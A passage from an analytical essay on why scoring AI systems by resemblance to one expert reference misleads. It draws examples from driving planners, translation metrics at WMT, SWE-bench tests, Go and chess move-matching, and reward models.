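The log-coupled gap was no smaller on a random sample of 50 scenarios, at 16.7 points. It was also larger in light traffic than in dense traffic. Hajieghrary and colleagues explain that dense traffic often leaves only one feasible path, close to the human's, while an open road allows other good ones. This fits the toy case, where the penalty should grow with the number of good answers.

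Although the average difference on safety was near zero, W-SQP did worse than the replay by 2.9 points on keeping off surfaces a car shouldn't cross, by 2.3 on speed limits and by 2.1 on staying on the drivable surface. A gain of 2.6 points on following distance helped offset these losses, though most passengers would care more about staying on the road than about a longer gap to the car ahead. Some of the gain may also be spurious, because a replayed driver cannot respond when the simulated traffic behaves differently from the recording.

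The three losses also occurred mostly where W-SQP strayed furthest from the human path, averaging 4.8 points in the half of the scenarios with the most divergence and zero in the other half. Distance from the log was therefore partly a sign of bad driving in this test. The decomposition shows that a log-coupled rule penalizes divergence whether or not it does harm, but it does not show that the divergence was harmless in each case.

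Hajieghrary and colleagues built the evaluator themselves and used only one dataset and one model of how other drivers react. Even the human driver scored 55% on the evaluator's rule about side clearance, so the percentages are useful for comparing planners but not for measuring safety. The researchers also point out that two established benchmarks, nuPlan and Waymax, already report resemblance to the log separately from their closed-loop driving scores. The premium is a risk for evaluators who combine the two, as the researchers do in their 25-rule average.

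### Word overlap in translation and summarising

Translators have even more freedom than drivers, but for two decades researchers have scored machine translation mainly by its overlap with one human version. The standard measure, BLEU, dates from 2002. It computes the share of short word sequences in a machine's translation that also appear in the reference, and lowers the score of translations that are too short. ROUGE, introduced two years later for summaries, usually computes instead the share of the reference's words or sequences that appear in the machine's summary.

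Suppose the reference reads "The committee postponed the vote until Monday." One system writes "The committee put off the ballot to Monday", which is correct. Another writes "The committee postponed the vote until Sunday", which is wrong. Only 4 of the 8 words in the correct sentence appear in the reference, compared with 6 of the 7 in the wrong one. ROUGE counts how many of the reference's words appear in the system's output, and it also scores the wrong sentence higher, with 6 of 7 words against 4 of 7. Summaries are harder still to score this way, because two good editors may choose different facts from the same article, and training a summariser on ROUGE rewards it for guessing one editor's choice.

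WMT, an annual conference on machine translation, tests such measures against human ratings. The title of its 2022 report includes "Stop using BLEU", and the 2023 title also criticizes reference translations ("references are not innocent"), according to the bibliography of *Mind Which Bird You Favour* (2026). The 2025 results were more favourable to word overlap, which is what BLEU measures. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) compared 48 automatic measures with human ratings across 16 language pairs, 14 of which had reference translations.

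They report two kinds of agreement instead of ordinary correlations. The first is whether the measure and the human raters rank the same system higher in each pair of translation systems, with similar statistical confidence. Guessing would score about 0.5. The second is whether the measure ranks different translations of one passage in the same order as the human raters. Both scores are averages over the 14 language pairs with references.

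| Measure | Ranking systems | Ranking translations of one passage |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 as an LLM judge | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| YiSi-1 (similarity of word meanings) | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| chrF (overlap of character sequences) | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| BLEU | 0.770 | 0.543 |
| COMET-22 (trained on human ratings) | 0.709 | 0.539 |
| Control that sees only the source text | 0.509 | 0.193 |

Language models were best at ranking systems, but simple comparisons with a reference were better at ranking translations of a single passage. Lavie and colleagues did not expect BLEU and chrF to outperform COMET-22, and they don't fully explain the result. The passages were longer and harder than in earlier years, and the languages were more varied.

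They did identify one contributing cause. Some of the competing translation systems had been tuned to score well on automatic measures, including COMET. When the researchers kept only systems that were unlikely to have been tuned this way, COMET-22's agreement with human raters on ranking systems rose from 0.709 to 0.770, while BLEU's barely changed, from 0.770 to 0.769. BLEU's advantage had therefore come at least partly from how few developers now optimise for it, and a team that chose BLEU for this reason and then trained on it could lose the benefit. The conference's organisers had warned of a similar bias when they released an early automatic ranking. In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) said the ranking might favour systems that generate several translations and use a quality measure to choose among them.

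The quality of the reference also mattered. Human raters scored the reference translations alongside the machines' output. In five language pairs, they ranked the reference alone in first place. In three others it ranked much lower, for example between 11th and 13th of 19 for English to Chinese. BLEU's agreement with raters on ranking systems was 0.15 lower in these three pairs than in the other five. Several language models that judged translations without a reference agreed with raters more closely in the three pairs, by as much as 0.20. The groups are small and differ in other ways, but one would expect this pattern if machines now often produce the toy case's fourth answer. In another part of the competition, programs that corrected translations could improve them, but often by moving them further from the human reference.

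Averages over many languages can also hide failures. *Open Machine Translation for Esperanto* (2026) found that BLEU ranked translations from Spanish into Esperanto hardly better than chance, though it did moderately well in the other direction. COMET and another learned measure did better, even though their fine-tuning included no Esperanto. Small BLEU differences are also weak evidence. Lavie and colleagues estimate that two systems must differ by 3.0 BLEU points for an 80% chance that human raters would find a significant difference in the same direction, yet researchers have commonly treated half a point as meaningful.

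In 2026, the organisers reduced the role of automatic scores. According to Kocmi (2026), in *WMT26 General MT shared task*, people are to rate every competing system, and no automatic measure will filter the systems first. WMT26 (2026) provides references for only some language pairs, and labels each reference as a human translation, a machine translation corrected by a person, or an automatic translation. Machine Translate's *WMT26* lists the findings on automatic evaluation under the title "Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators", which suggests that smaller language models can also judge translation quality.

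### Close on average but wrong about the order

As the essay-grading example showed, a score with a low average error can still be a poor way to choose between outputs. Suppose experts rate ten designs between 0.5 and 0.7. A program that gives every design 0.6 is never off by more than 0.1, but it can't identify the best one.

Seibert (2026), in *Comparing Domain-Model Similarity Metrics Against Human Expert Ratings*, found something similar in software engineering. A domain model is a diagram of the things a program has to represent, such as patients and appointments, with their attributes and relationships. Language models had drawn 39 diagrams from written descriptions, and human graders had compared each with an expert's diagram. The graders gave full credit for an equivalent design, even one with a different structure, and half credit for a partial match. Seibert implemented five published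 similarity measures and compared their scores with the graders'. The table shows the results for relationships, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Basis of the measure | Average distance from graders | Correlation with graders |
|---|---|---|
| List of mistakes | 0.13 | −0.13 |
| Largest shared structure | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| Number of edits needed | 0.18 | 0.37 |
| Structural similarity | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| Similarity of names and meaning | 0.27 | 0.42 |

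The two measures whose scores were closest to the graders' on average were almost no help in predicting which diagrams the graders preferred. The measure whose scores were furthest away best matched the graders' ranking. Its scores were too high by a nearly constant amount, and a simple rescaling cut their average distance from the graders' scores to 0.11. Seibert therefore advises choosing a measure by how well it preserves the graders' ranking.

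That advice is sound for anyone who wants to pick the best output, but 39 comparisons are too few to settle which measure to use. Even if the comparisons were independent, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.42 would run from about 0.12 to 0.65, and they aren't fully independent because they share eight expert diagrams. The rescaling also used the same 39 cases it was tested on, and the ratings come from a small group of graders.

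Seibert's examples include two opposite kinds of error. One expert diagram of a medical laboratory had business hours as a separate item, while a language model gave the laboratory an opening time and a closing time. The graders accepted the two times as equivalent, but the measure based on mistakes counted business hours as missing. The measure based on edits made the opposite error. It matched the laboratory's address to a fee for changing or cancelling an appointment because the two attributes had the same data type, but the graders judged the address missing. Errors like these can cancel out in an average and still put the cases in the wrong order.

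### Tests built around one accepted patch

The tests in a coding benchmark may depend on one expert's solution, even though the benchmark runs a program instead of comparing its text with an expert's. SWE-bench takes reported problems from open-source projects and the patch (a set of code changes) that the project's maintainers accepted for each. An AI system gets the report and the old code and writes its own patch. The benchmark then runs the project's tests, including tests that came with the accepted patch.

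Suppose a bug report asks for a clearer warning when a file is missing. The accepted patch prints "File not found", and its test checks for those exact words. A system that prints "No such file" fails the test even though it has solved the reported problem. Another system prints the expected words and passes, even though it also breaks a feature that no test covers.

In February 2026, OpenAI reported an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a human-screened subset of 500 SWE-bench problems. The audit covered 138 problems that models often failed to solve, and found that at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark. The share is probably lower among the other 362 problems, since the audit focused on problems where failures were common.

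The audit also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems. This makes the faulty tests an even worse measure, because a model that has memorized the accepted patch can reproduce details missing from the report, while a more capable model that works from the report alone would fail. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found evidence of the second error in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). It asked maintainers whether they would accept patches that had passed the tests, and they would have turned down roughly half. The patches came from AI systems of 2024 and 2025, which had no chance to revise their work after comments, as human contributors normally do. The result is therefore better evidence of what passing the tests means than of what the systems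 could eventually achieve.

The two errors need separate counts because they can cancel out in the pass rate. Suppose a system writes 100 patches, of which a maintainer would accept 60. The tests reject 12 of those 60 and pass 12 of the 40 bad ones. The pass rate is 60%, which matches the share of good patches, but the tests were wrong about 24 patches, and a fifth of those that passed are bad. Loosening the tests would pass some of the rejected good patches but might also pass more bad ones, and adding stricter tests could do the reverse.

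When tests reject good work, training pushes a system towards the expert's particular solution. Training can also push a system towards whatever the tests overlook if they accept poor work.

### Collecting more than one reference

An obvious remedy is to collect several expert answers and accept a match with any of them, as BLEU's original design allowed. In the toy case, if a share f of experts choose a given answer, the chance that it appears among k references is 1 − (1 − f)^k.

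| References per case | Always A | Varies as experts do | Always C | Better fourth answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 38% | 20% | 0% |
| 3 | 88% | 73% | 49% | 0% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 97% | 89% | 0% |

Using three references reduces the unfairness to varied systems, and using ten nearly removes it. Extra references don't help the fourth answer, because no expert gives it. Several references therefore work well when the experts together know almost all the good answers, as with short factual questions. Long translations and computer programs have so many good answers that ten references cover only a small part of them.

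More references also add more mistakes. If each has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one of ten is wrong is 40%. A system can then earn credit by matching a wrong reference. Requiring a match with most of the references would reduce this risk, but it would again favor the most common answer.

The pooling methods that helped with experts' mistakes can do harm when there are several good answers. If one driver passes a stopped lorry on the left and another on the right, both paths are good, but their average runs into the lorry. An evaluator should compare the system with each path separately and keep the best match.

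There is usually only one recording of each driving situation, so an evaluator can't collect more references without staging the scene again. Hajieghrary and colleagues' log-independent rules need no reference because they check properties that any good path should have. Human raters at WMT similarly mark the errors in a translation instead of comparing it with another one. Both methods can reward the fourth answer. But the rules cover only what somebody thought to write down, and a planner trained on them could neglect everything else, as in Neth's model of omitted features. Human raters can notice a fault that nobody listed, but someone has to pay them to read every new output.

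## Matching single decisions in Go, chess and driving

A driver or a chess player makes a long series of decisions, each of which helps create the next situation they face. The easiest way to score a system on such a task is to show it each situation from a recording of an expert and count how often it makes the expert's choice. This is called open-loop evaluation because the system's answers don't affect what it sees next. In closed-loop evaluation, the system plays the game or drives the car, usually in a simulator, so its decisions affect the situations it faces later. The two methods can give different results because some departures from the expert's choices do far more harm than others, and because an early error can take the system into situations that the recording doesn't contain.

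### What a match rate leaves out

One formula shows both reasons. Suppose that an expert and a system play many games against the same opponent, and that the expert always makes the same move in the same position. Let V be the chance of winning if the expert plays on from the current position. Her own moves leave V unchanged on average, because V already assumes that she will make them, and so do the opponent's, because V allows for how the opponent plays. When the system moves, V may change. Let A be the average change that its move causes, which is zero whenever it picks the expert's move. V starts at the expert's win rate and ends at 1 for a win or 0 for a loss, so

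system's win rate − expert's win rate = average, over the system's games, of the sum of A over its moves.

An open-loop match rate measures how often the system departs from the expert, but not the size or sign of A. It also uses the positions that the expert reached, whereas the sum runs over the positions that the system reaches.

Suppose an expert wins half of her games, which last 100 moves each. A system that departs from her moves 50 times a game, lowering its chance of winning by a tenth of a percentage point each time, wins 45% of its games. A system that departs only 5 times but loses 4 points each time wins 30%. A system that departs 50 times and gains a tenth of a point each time wins 55%. Ranking these systems by agreement with the expert would put the worst player first and tie the other two.

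Suppose a car makes 100 decisions on a trip, one at each step, and errs on 1% of them as long as it is somewhere a human driver might be. Its open-loop score, measured on recorded situations, is 99% however well it recovers from errors. If it recovers from each error at once, it spends an average of one step in 100 off course. If it can never recover, it is still on course at step t only if it has made no errors, which has probability 0.99^t. Adding up the chance of being off course at each step gives an average of about 37 steps off course. If the car needs ten steps on average to get back, the average is about 8 steps.

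In 2010, Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell gave an upper bound on this kind of damage. Let ε be the error rate in situations that the expert reaches, let T be the number of steps, and let the loss at each step be between 0 and 1. The chance that the first error comes at step t is at most ε, and the loss is at most 1 at each of the T − t + 1 steps from then on. Summing ε(T − t + 1) over all steps gives εT(T + 1)/2, which is at most εT². The possible extra loss therefore grows with the square of the trip's length, whereas with instant recovery it grows only in proportion to the length. In the example without recovery, doubling a trip from 10 steps to 20 raises the average time off course nearly fourfold, from 0.5 steps to 2.0.

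The bound describes the worst case, and in many tasks mistakes do less damage. A car that drifts a little on a straight road can steer back, and a chess player who wastes a move may still win. How well a match rate predicts performance therefore depends on how easily the system can recover from its mistakes, and a recording of the expert rarely shows this.

### Professional moves and winning moves in Go

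*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned the board game Go without seeing any human games. Earlier versions of AlphaGo had first learned to predict human moves and then improved by playing against themselves. AlphaGo Zero played against itself from the start, at first making random moves.

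AlphaGo Zero's neural network took a position as input and produced a probability for each move and an estimate of who would win. A search procedure then used the network to explore possible continuations, 1,600 per move during training, and usually found a better move than the network's first choice. Training moved the network's probabilities towards those produced by the search, and its estimate towards the actual winner. AlphaGo Zero therefore also learned by raising a similarity score. But its reference was a stronger version of itself, which improved as the network did, and the results of finished games kept the training directed at winning.

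For comparison, Silver and colleagues trained a network of the same design on human games. They tested both networks on a separate set of professional games, measuring how often each network's top-ranked move matched the professional's and how well it predicted the winner. The prediction error ranges from 0 to 1, and a network that always gave both players even odds would score 0.25.

| Network | Professional moves matched | Error in predicting the winner |
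|---|---|---|
| Trained on human games | 54.3% | 0.207 |
| Self-play, same size, 3 days of training | 49.0% | 0.177 |
| Self-play, larger, 40 days of training | 51.3% | 0.180 |

The human-trained network matched more professional moves, but the self-play program was beating it within the first 24 hours of training. The self-play network also better predicted who would win games between professionals, although it had not been trained on any. The preprint's text contradicts its own table by stating that the human-trained network predicted outcomes better. *Nature* seems to have printed a corrected sentence, since the English text that COCO reproduces beside a Chinese translation in *【论文翻译】Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* has "moves" in place of outcomes.

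The comparison is an imperfect test of imitating professionals because the human games used for training came from amateurs on an online server. The network matched 60.4% of the moves in unseen games from that server, so it had learned amateur play better than professional play. A network trained on professional games might have matched professionals more often and also played better. The experiment still shows that one network can match professional moves five percentage points more often than another and play much worse.

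In a second, more controlled experiment, Silver and colleagues trained four networks on the same two million self-play games and varied only the design. Replacing the older type of network with a newer one raised agreement with professionals and improved the program by more than 600 points on the Elo rating scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. Merging the network that proposed moves with the one that judged positions slightly lowered agreement with professionals but added about another 600 points, enough by itself to win about 97% of games against the unmerged version.

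An engineer who picked designs by how well they matched professionals' moves would have accepted the first change and rejected the merger. Silver and colleagues attribute the merger's benefit partly to faster computation, but more to learning both jobs together, which gave the network a better general picture of the board. Neither advantage has much to do with predicting a professional's next move.

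A system's agreement with experts can fall because the system has improved, as AlphaGo Zero's corner play shows. Professionals know many standard corner sequences, and AlphaGo Zero rediscovered several of them. After 47 hours of training, the one it played most often was common in professional play. Later it found a variation that professionals had not known and came to play it more often. A test that scored only the match to professionals in that corner would have rated the 47-hour version above the later, stronger one.

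Human games can still be useful for training. AlphaGo Master started from human data, improved through self-play, and beat leading professionals 60–0 in online games. It lost 89–11 to AlphaGo Zero, but the two differed in more than their use of human data, since AlphaGo Zero was larger and AlphaGo Master relied on hand-designed features. Imitation gave AlphaGo Master a workable start, but its later training had a target other than matching human moves.

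### Whether professionals err on half their moves

AlphaGo Zero plays Go far better than any human and disagrees with professionals on about half their moves. Gavin Leech concludes that the best humans must play a suboptimal move at least half the time. Go has few rules and gives quick, objective feedback, so people should learn it unusually well, and experts in messier fields can be expected to do no better.

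Go positions often have several good moves, but the argument assumes that each has only one best move. Two perfect players can choose differently in the same position without either making a mistake. Even the network trained on human games failed to predict 45.7% of the professionals' moves, and another professional would have failed to predict some too. Nobody can tell how much of AlphaGo Zero's disagreement with professionals is unusual without knowing how often two professionals agree.

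The match rate also describes a much weaker player than the one Leech has in mind, because it measures the network's first choice before any search. Without search, the larger network was rated 3,055, compared with 5,185 for the full program. AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016, was rated 3,739. A 4–1 score corresponds to a gap of about 240 points, which would put Lee Sedol near 3,500, although five games allow only a rough estimate. The network without search was therefore probably weaker than the best humans, and the human may have been right in many of the disagreements.

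In reply to a reader, Leech also acknowledges that the argument treats a game as a set of separate moves, when a move can be right as part of one plan and wrong as part of another. The reader had pointed out that AlphaGo tries to maximise its chance of winning, not its margin, so it plays safe, unexciting moves once it is ahead. Dozens of moves may then keep the win almost certain. A professional who prefers a livelier one gives up almost nothing, but the choice counts as a full disagreement in the match rate.

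Leech's conclusion could still be correct. AlphaGo Zero's new corner variations suggest that some professional habits were second-best, and a mistake too small for any human to notice is still a mistake. Testing the claim would require the quantity A from the formula above. An analyst could have the full program estimate the chance of winning after the professional's move and after its own preferred move, then count how often the difference exceeds some threshold. Professionals might err on most moves with a threshold of zero, but on only a few with a threshold of two percentage points.

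### Chess programs meant to play like people

Chess programs have played better than any human since about 2005, so developers have no reason to use human games to build a strong opponent. But people also want practice partners at their own level. McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues therefore set out to predict which move a person of a given skill would make, using the human move as the standard, in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020).

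They used games from Lichess, a free website where people had played more than a billion games. For each of nine skill levels, they drew 10,000 games between players of that level. They threw out the opening moves, which people often know by heart, and moves made with less than 30 seconds left, which may be nearly random. About 500,000 positions remained at each level.

The usual way to make a chess engine beatable is to limit how many moves ahead it looks. McIlroy-Young and colleagues tested 15 versions of the engine Stockfish, each with a different limit, and found that weakening it to a beginner's strength did not make it play like a beginner. Apart from some irregularities, the stronger versions predicted human moves better at almost every level of skill, and the strongest version was the best predictor even for fairly weak players.

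This is probably because even weak players find a good move in many positions, such as those where they can take back a piece that has just captured one of theirs, and a stronger engine agrees with them more often in those positions. Limiting an engine's search makes it play worse, but its mistakes differ from the ones people make, so they don't raise its score. Another engine, Leela, which learned through self-play as AlphaGo Zero did, matched people better than the limited versions of Stockfish. It matched players of every level about equally well, so it didn't reflect the differences between weak and strong players either.

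McIlroy-Young and colleagues then used the design of AlphaZero, AlphaGo Zero's successor, for Maia, a program trained on human games. Maia predicts moves without search. Its nine versions, one for each skill level, predict between 46% and 52% of human moves, well above the rates for Stockfish or Leela, according to the summary in *Aligning superhuman AI with human behaviour* (2020).

Each version of Maia predicts moves best for players near the level it learned from, and less well for weaker and stronger players. If matching depended only on playing well, every version would match the strongest players best, as the versions of Stockfish do. The peaks therefore show more clearly than the average match rate that Maia has learned habits specific to each level, including some of that level's mistakes. When imitation is the aim, evaluators in other fields could also test whether a model of one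 group matches that group better than it matches others.

Even when a program is meant to resemble people, it can score a higher match rate by playing better than they do, because the measure favours the most common answer. Suppose that in a certain kind of position 60% of players find the good move, and the rest split evenly among four different mistakes. A program that always plays the good move scores 60%, while one that chooses moves in the same proportions as people scores only 40%. A developer who wants a realistic practice partner should also check how often the program errs, how badly, and what rating it earns against people.

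McIlroy-Young and colleagues also trained a separate network to predict when a player is about to make a serious mistake, which could help a teaching program step in at the right moment. Researchers have since adapted human-like models to individual players. Such a model predicts its own player's moves better than a general one, and can help identify who played a set of anonymous games. Later human-like programs include Maia-2, which covers all skill levels with one model, and Allie, which also imitates how long people think before they move.

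### Why recorded driving is a poor examination

Driving combines the difficulties of both games. The aim is a safe and efficient trip, just as the aim in Go is to win, but driving has no final score as clear as a win, so developers have relied heavily on comparison with human drivers. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, trace the approach back to ALVINN, a neural network that turned images of the road into steering commands. Behaviour cloning of this kind had an obvious flaw at junctions, where the same view can call for a left or right turn depending on the destination. Developers solved that by also giving the network a navigation command, but this did not address the errors that build up once the car leaves the paths that human drivers take.

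In 2018, Felipe Codevilla and colleagues found that two driving networks with the same prediction error on recordings could drive very differently. Developers nevertheless kept using displacement error, the distance in metres between where a system plans to be over the next few seconds and where the human driver went. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes two results that damaged the metric's reputation. In a 2023 competition on nuPlan, a set of recorded drives with a simulator, the system that ranked first when compared with recordings (open loop) performed poorly when it drove in the simulator (closed loop), and Dauner and colleagues found no meaningful correlation between displacement error and driving quality. Li and colleagues then showed that a small network with no view of the road could match the best planners' displacement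 error on nuScenes, another collection of recorded drives, using only the car's own speed and acceleration.

A blind planner can score well because drivers mostly continue their current motion. Suppose that in 95 of 100 recorded moments the driver keeps going, and a blind planner that extends the current motion is off by 0.2 metres. In the other 5, the driver brakes for an obstacle and the blind planner is off by 12 metres. Its average error is 0.79 metres. A careful planner that always stops for obstacles, but keeps a slightly different speed and lane position from the driver, gets a worse score if it is off by 0.9 metres every time.

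Access to the car's own motion can also lead to causal confusion, in which an imitating network responds to something that accompanies the expert's decision instead of to what caused it. Pim de Haan and colleagues illustrated this in 2019 with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. Braking usually lasts for a while, so in a recording the light reliably predicts that the driver will be braking a moment later. A network can learn to brake whenever the light is on instead of responding to the pedestrian in the road. It will do well on recorded trips, where a human has already seen the pedestrian and started to brake. When the network drives, the light comes on only if the network brakes first, so nothing prompts it to start braking.

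Speed can mislead a network in the same way. In a recording, falling speed is a sign that the driver has noticed a reason to slow down. When the network is driving, the speed reflects only the network's own earlier decisions. This is a case of causal Goodhart, because speed stops being a useful cue once the network controls it. More training data of the same kind doesn't necessarily help, since speed predicts the driver's decisions in all of it.

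### Close to the human path and still in a collision

A system that does look at the road can also plan a path close to the human driver's and still drive badly. *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (Zhang, Golchoubian and colleagues, 2026) studied VaVAM, a model that plans a path from camera images. The model drove in HUGSIM, a simulator built from recordings of real streets. The median distance between its plans and the human driver's path was 1.2 metres in episodes that ended in a collision and 2.0 metres in episodes that the car completed.

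The medians show that a larger distance from the human path did not by itself indicate a higher risk of a crash. They don't show that staying close to the human path causes collisions, because they pool all the episodes, and harder scenes probably produce both more collisions and smaller distances. For example, dense traffic is slow, and slow cars can't stray far in a few seconds. If a plan gets the speed wrong by 10%, after three seconds it is off by 0.9 metres at 3 metres per second but by 3.6 metres at 12. A collision may also end an episode before the car has moved far from the human path. And some of the simulator's harder scenes contain vehicles that steer towards the car on purpose, which the human driver never had to face.

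Zhang and colleagues got better evidence by changing the plans directly. A plan is a row of points that the car should pass through. Displacement error checks each point separately, so it doesn't measure whether a car could follow them. A plan whose points lie alternately 0.2 metres to the left and right of the human path, at half-second intervals, has an average error of only 0.2 metres, but following it exactly would throw the passengers from side to side with about a third of the force of gravity. A smooth path 0.3 metres to one side has a larger error but is comfortable.

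The method smooths the model's plan without changing the model. It keeps the plan's last point and the car's recent positions fixed, and moves the points in between only slightly. The table shows results on 34 scenes for VaVAM and an older model, UniAD. The change in distance comes from comparing each plan before and after smoothing in the same situation, so scene difficulty can't explain it.

| Planner | Change in average distance from the human path | Points that break a limit on turning or acceleration | Closed-loop score |
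|---|---|---|---|
| VaVAM | – | 44% | 23.1 |
| VaVAM, smoothed | −0.03 m | 0% | 39.6 |
| UniAD | – | 16% | 27.8 |
| UniAD, smoothed | +0.03 m | 0% | 37.3 |

Smoothing moved the plans an average of 3 centimetres closer to the human path in one case and 3 centimetres further away in the other. No evaluator would choose between planners on such a small difference, yet the closed-loop scores rose by 16.5 and 9.5 points. Part of this gain may come directly from comfort, which smoothing improves and the score includes. But VaVAM's score also more than doubled in a second simulator, AlpaSim, where the score measures progress along the route without crashing or leaving the road.

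Over whole episodes, VaVAM's plans were closer to the human path on average with smoothing (1.66 metres instead of 2.53), while UniAD's were further away (2.02 instead of 1.86). Both models drove better with smoothing. A system can come closer to the human path because it drives well and avoids trouble, so closeness can correlate with good driving even if training for closeness would do little to improve the driving.

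### A better open-loop score

The trouble with displacement error could come from scoring decisions on recordings or from scoring them by their likeness to a human. NAVSIM, which has become the main benchmark for planners that work from camera images, helps to separate these explanations. It still shows the system a recorded moment and asks for a four-second plan. But it then works out what would happen if the car followed the plan while the other road users did what they did in the recording. Its basic score is

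NC × DAC × (5 × TTC + 2 × C + 5 × EP) / 12.

NC is zero if the plan causes a collision, and DAC is zero if it leaves the road, so either failure makes the whole score zero. The other terms reward keeping a safe time gap to possible collisions (TTC), comfort (C) and progress along the route (EP). No term measures similarity to the human driver, although a later version does not penalize a system for breaking a rule that the human also broke.

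Wang and colleagues at Bosch collected published results for planners tested on both NAVSIM and Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark with 220 short routes. For the eight planners with complete results, the rank correlation between the two scores was 0.90. For seven planners, they also report a correlation of −0.36 between displacement error and closed-loop performance, but the figures in their table give about −0.14. A strong negative correlation would have meant that planners with smaller errors tended to drive better. With only seven planners, neither value differs reliably from zero.

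The contrast suggests that scoring plans on recorded situations can be useful if the score is based on the plans' consequences. But the correlation comes from only eight planners, and its approximate 95% confidence interval runs from 0.55 to 0.98. Much of the correlation also depends on the three weakest planners, which rank last in the same order on both benchmarks. Among the other five the correlation is only 0.60, so NAVSIM would be much less useful to a developer choosing between leading systems than the overall correlation suggests.

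Progress along the route was the best single predictor of closed-loop performance, with a correlation of 0.83, while the correlation for avoiding collisions was only 0.45. Nearly all the planners scored between 98% and 99% on collisions, so that measure barely separated them. SafeDrive had the best collision record of the eight planners and ranked third on NAVSIM but fifth in closed loop. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to its caution, since Bench2Drive can penalise slow driving. Their explanation is doubtful because they also state that the scoring rules used for these results report speed separately and exclude it from the main score.

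Displacement error is sometimes useful too. Wang and colleagues cite work in which Waymo found that, within one family of models, open-loop error and closed-loop failures fell together in a regular way as the developers added data and computing power. The relationship did not hold between families. This fits the results from AlphaGo's designs, where one change moved agreement and strength together and another moved them apart. A team may be able to use a similarity score to judge whether more data is helping, but not to choose between two designs.

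### Models that plan a turn but cannot make it

NAVSIM does not score systems on their likeness to a human driver, but it keeps the other weakness of open-loop evaluation. Every situation is close to one that a human driver reached, so a system never has to deal with its own earlier errors. In *LaWanle*, Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters by having leading driving models make ordinary turns. They collected 269 turns from three simulators and counted only failures that were clearly the model's fault, such as leaving the road, stalling or missing the turn.

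Four of the models had scores on the newer version of NAVSIM, and their plans succeeded on 86% to 95% of its turns under a strict rule. In closed loop, under a more lenient rule, the same models completed 9% to 68% of the turns, depending on the model and the simulator. Replays of the human drives passed 88% to 100%. When a model failed, the car usually ran off the road or hit something beside it, and most failures did not involve other traffic.

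One direct comparison of open-loop and closed-loop error rates used a driving model called garage. In the open-loop test, which took each situation from a human's drive, garage's planned path went outside a one-metre corridor around the human's path on 2% to 3% of the frames inside a junction. In the closed-loop test, where garage drove on from its own positions, the figure was 12%, at least four times the open-loop rate.

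Gao and colleagues also showed that a small initial error can be enough to make a turn fail. When they rotated the car by 4 degrees as it entered the junction, models failed between about a fifth and a third of the turns they normally completed, depending on the model, though only when the rotation was towards one side. Moving the car sideways by 5 centimetres caused one failure in 176 runs. They then corrected each plan in 71 failed turns for the error in the car's heading, typically by less than 2 degrees, and 36 of the turns succeeded. With corrections of the same size in a random direction, only 3 did.

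In one simulator, four of the models completed 87% to 91% of straight stretches but only 33% to 56% of turns of the same length. Errors build up on straight roads too, but the car steers back. Straight roads therefore resemble the example in which the car recovers quickly, while junctions are closer to the one in which it doesn't. An average over all recorded frames hides this difference, because both kinds of road can have the same low error rate.

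A well-known remedy is to train a system on situations it reaches itself. In a method called DAgger, the developer lets the system drive, has a teacher label the right action in each situation, and adds these examples to the training data. Gao and colleagues applied it to an open-source model designed only to keep a car in its lane. Training on recorded drives raised the model's success rate on turns in AlpaSim from 19% to 51%, and closed-loop training raised it further to 76%. Leaving out the examples from situations the model reached itself lowered its success rate by 9 to 15 points across the three simulators. Most of the improvement therefore came from imitating recorded driving, and a substantial part of the rest came from training on the situations the model reached itself.

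Another common remedy, going back at least to a system called ChauffeurNet, is to push the car off its path during training and teach it to return. Gao and colleagues found that a model trained this way recovered from 23 of 27 artificial deviations, compared with 14 for a version trained for just as long without the new examples. But it completed no more of the ordinary turns in any of the simulators, even though the artificial deviations had been a reasonable stand-in for the errors that make a car fail a turn.

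Closed-loop scores also have weaknesses. The developers of five models in the study had trained each model or reported its results on a particular simulator. On average, these models completed 64% of turns in that simulator and 36% elsewhere. One of them, WA-JEPA, completed 68% of turns in HUGSIM but only 9% in AlpaSim. In HUGSIM, garage and WA-JEPA had the same overall score, 0.46, although garage completed only 51% of turns. The overall score depends heavily on how a system reacts to vehicles the simulator adds. A replay of the human drive, which can't react to them, scored 0.88 without the added vehicles and 0.15 with them.

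Some closed-loop tests still compare the system with the human driver. AlpaSim stops counting progress once the car leaves a four-metre corridor around the recorded route, so a safe detour around a blocked lane could end the run and lower the system's score. This is a mild form of the imitation premium. Making a system face the consequences of its own decisions solves the problem of compounding errors, but the evaluator still has to decide what counts as driving well.

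## Judges and reward models trained on expert ratings

Nobody has a rule for what makes a good summary, essay or medical answer, but experts can recognise one when they read it. Because experts are slow and expensive, developers often build a model to stand in for them. They may train a reward model on the experts' ratings, or they may use an LLM judge, a general language model instructed to grade outputs, and check its grades against human ones. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, argues that reward models for training and scoring models for evaluation do much the same job, although the two groups of researchers seldom cite each other.

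### What agreement with the raters shows

Suppose a health service wants a system that answers patients' questions. Doctors compare 1,000 pairs of answers from several existing systems and mark the better answer in each pair. A developer trains a reward model on 800 of these pairs and finds that it picks the doctors' choice in 80% of the other 200. The developer can use this result to estimate, to within about 6 percentage points, how often the model would agree with the same doctors on more pairs of the same kind.

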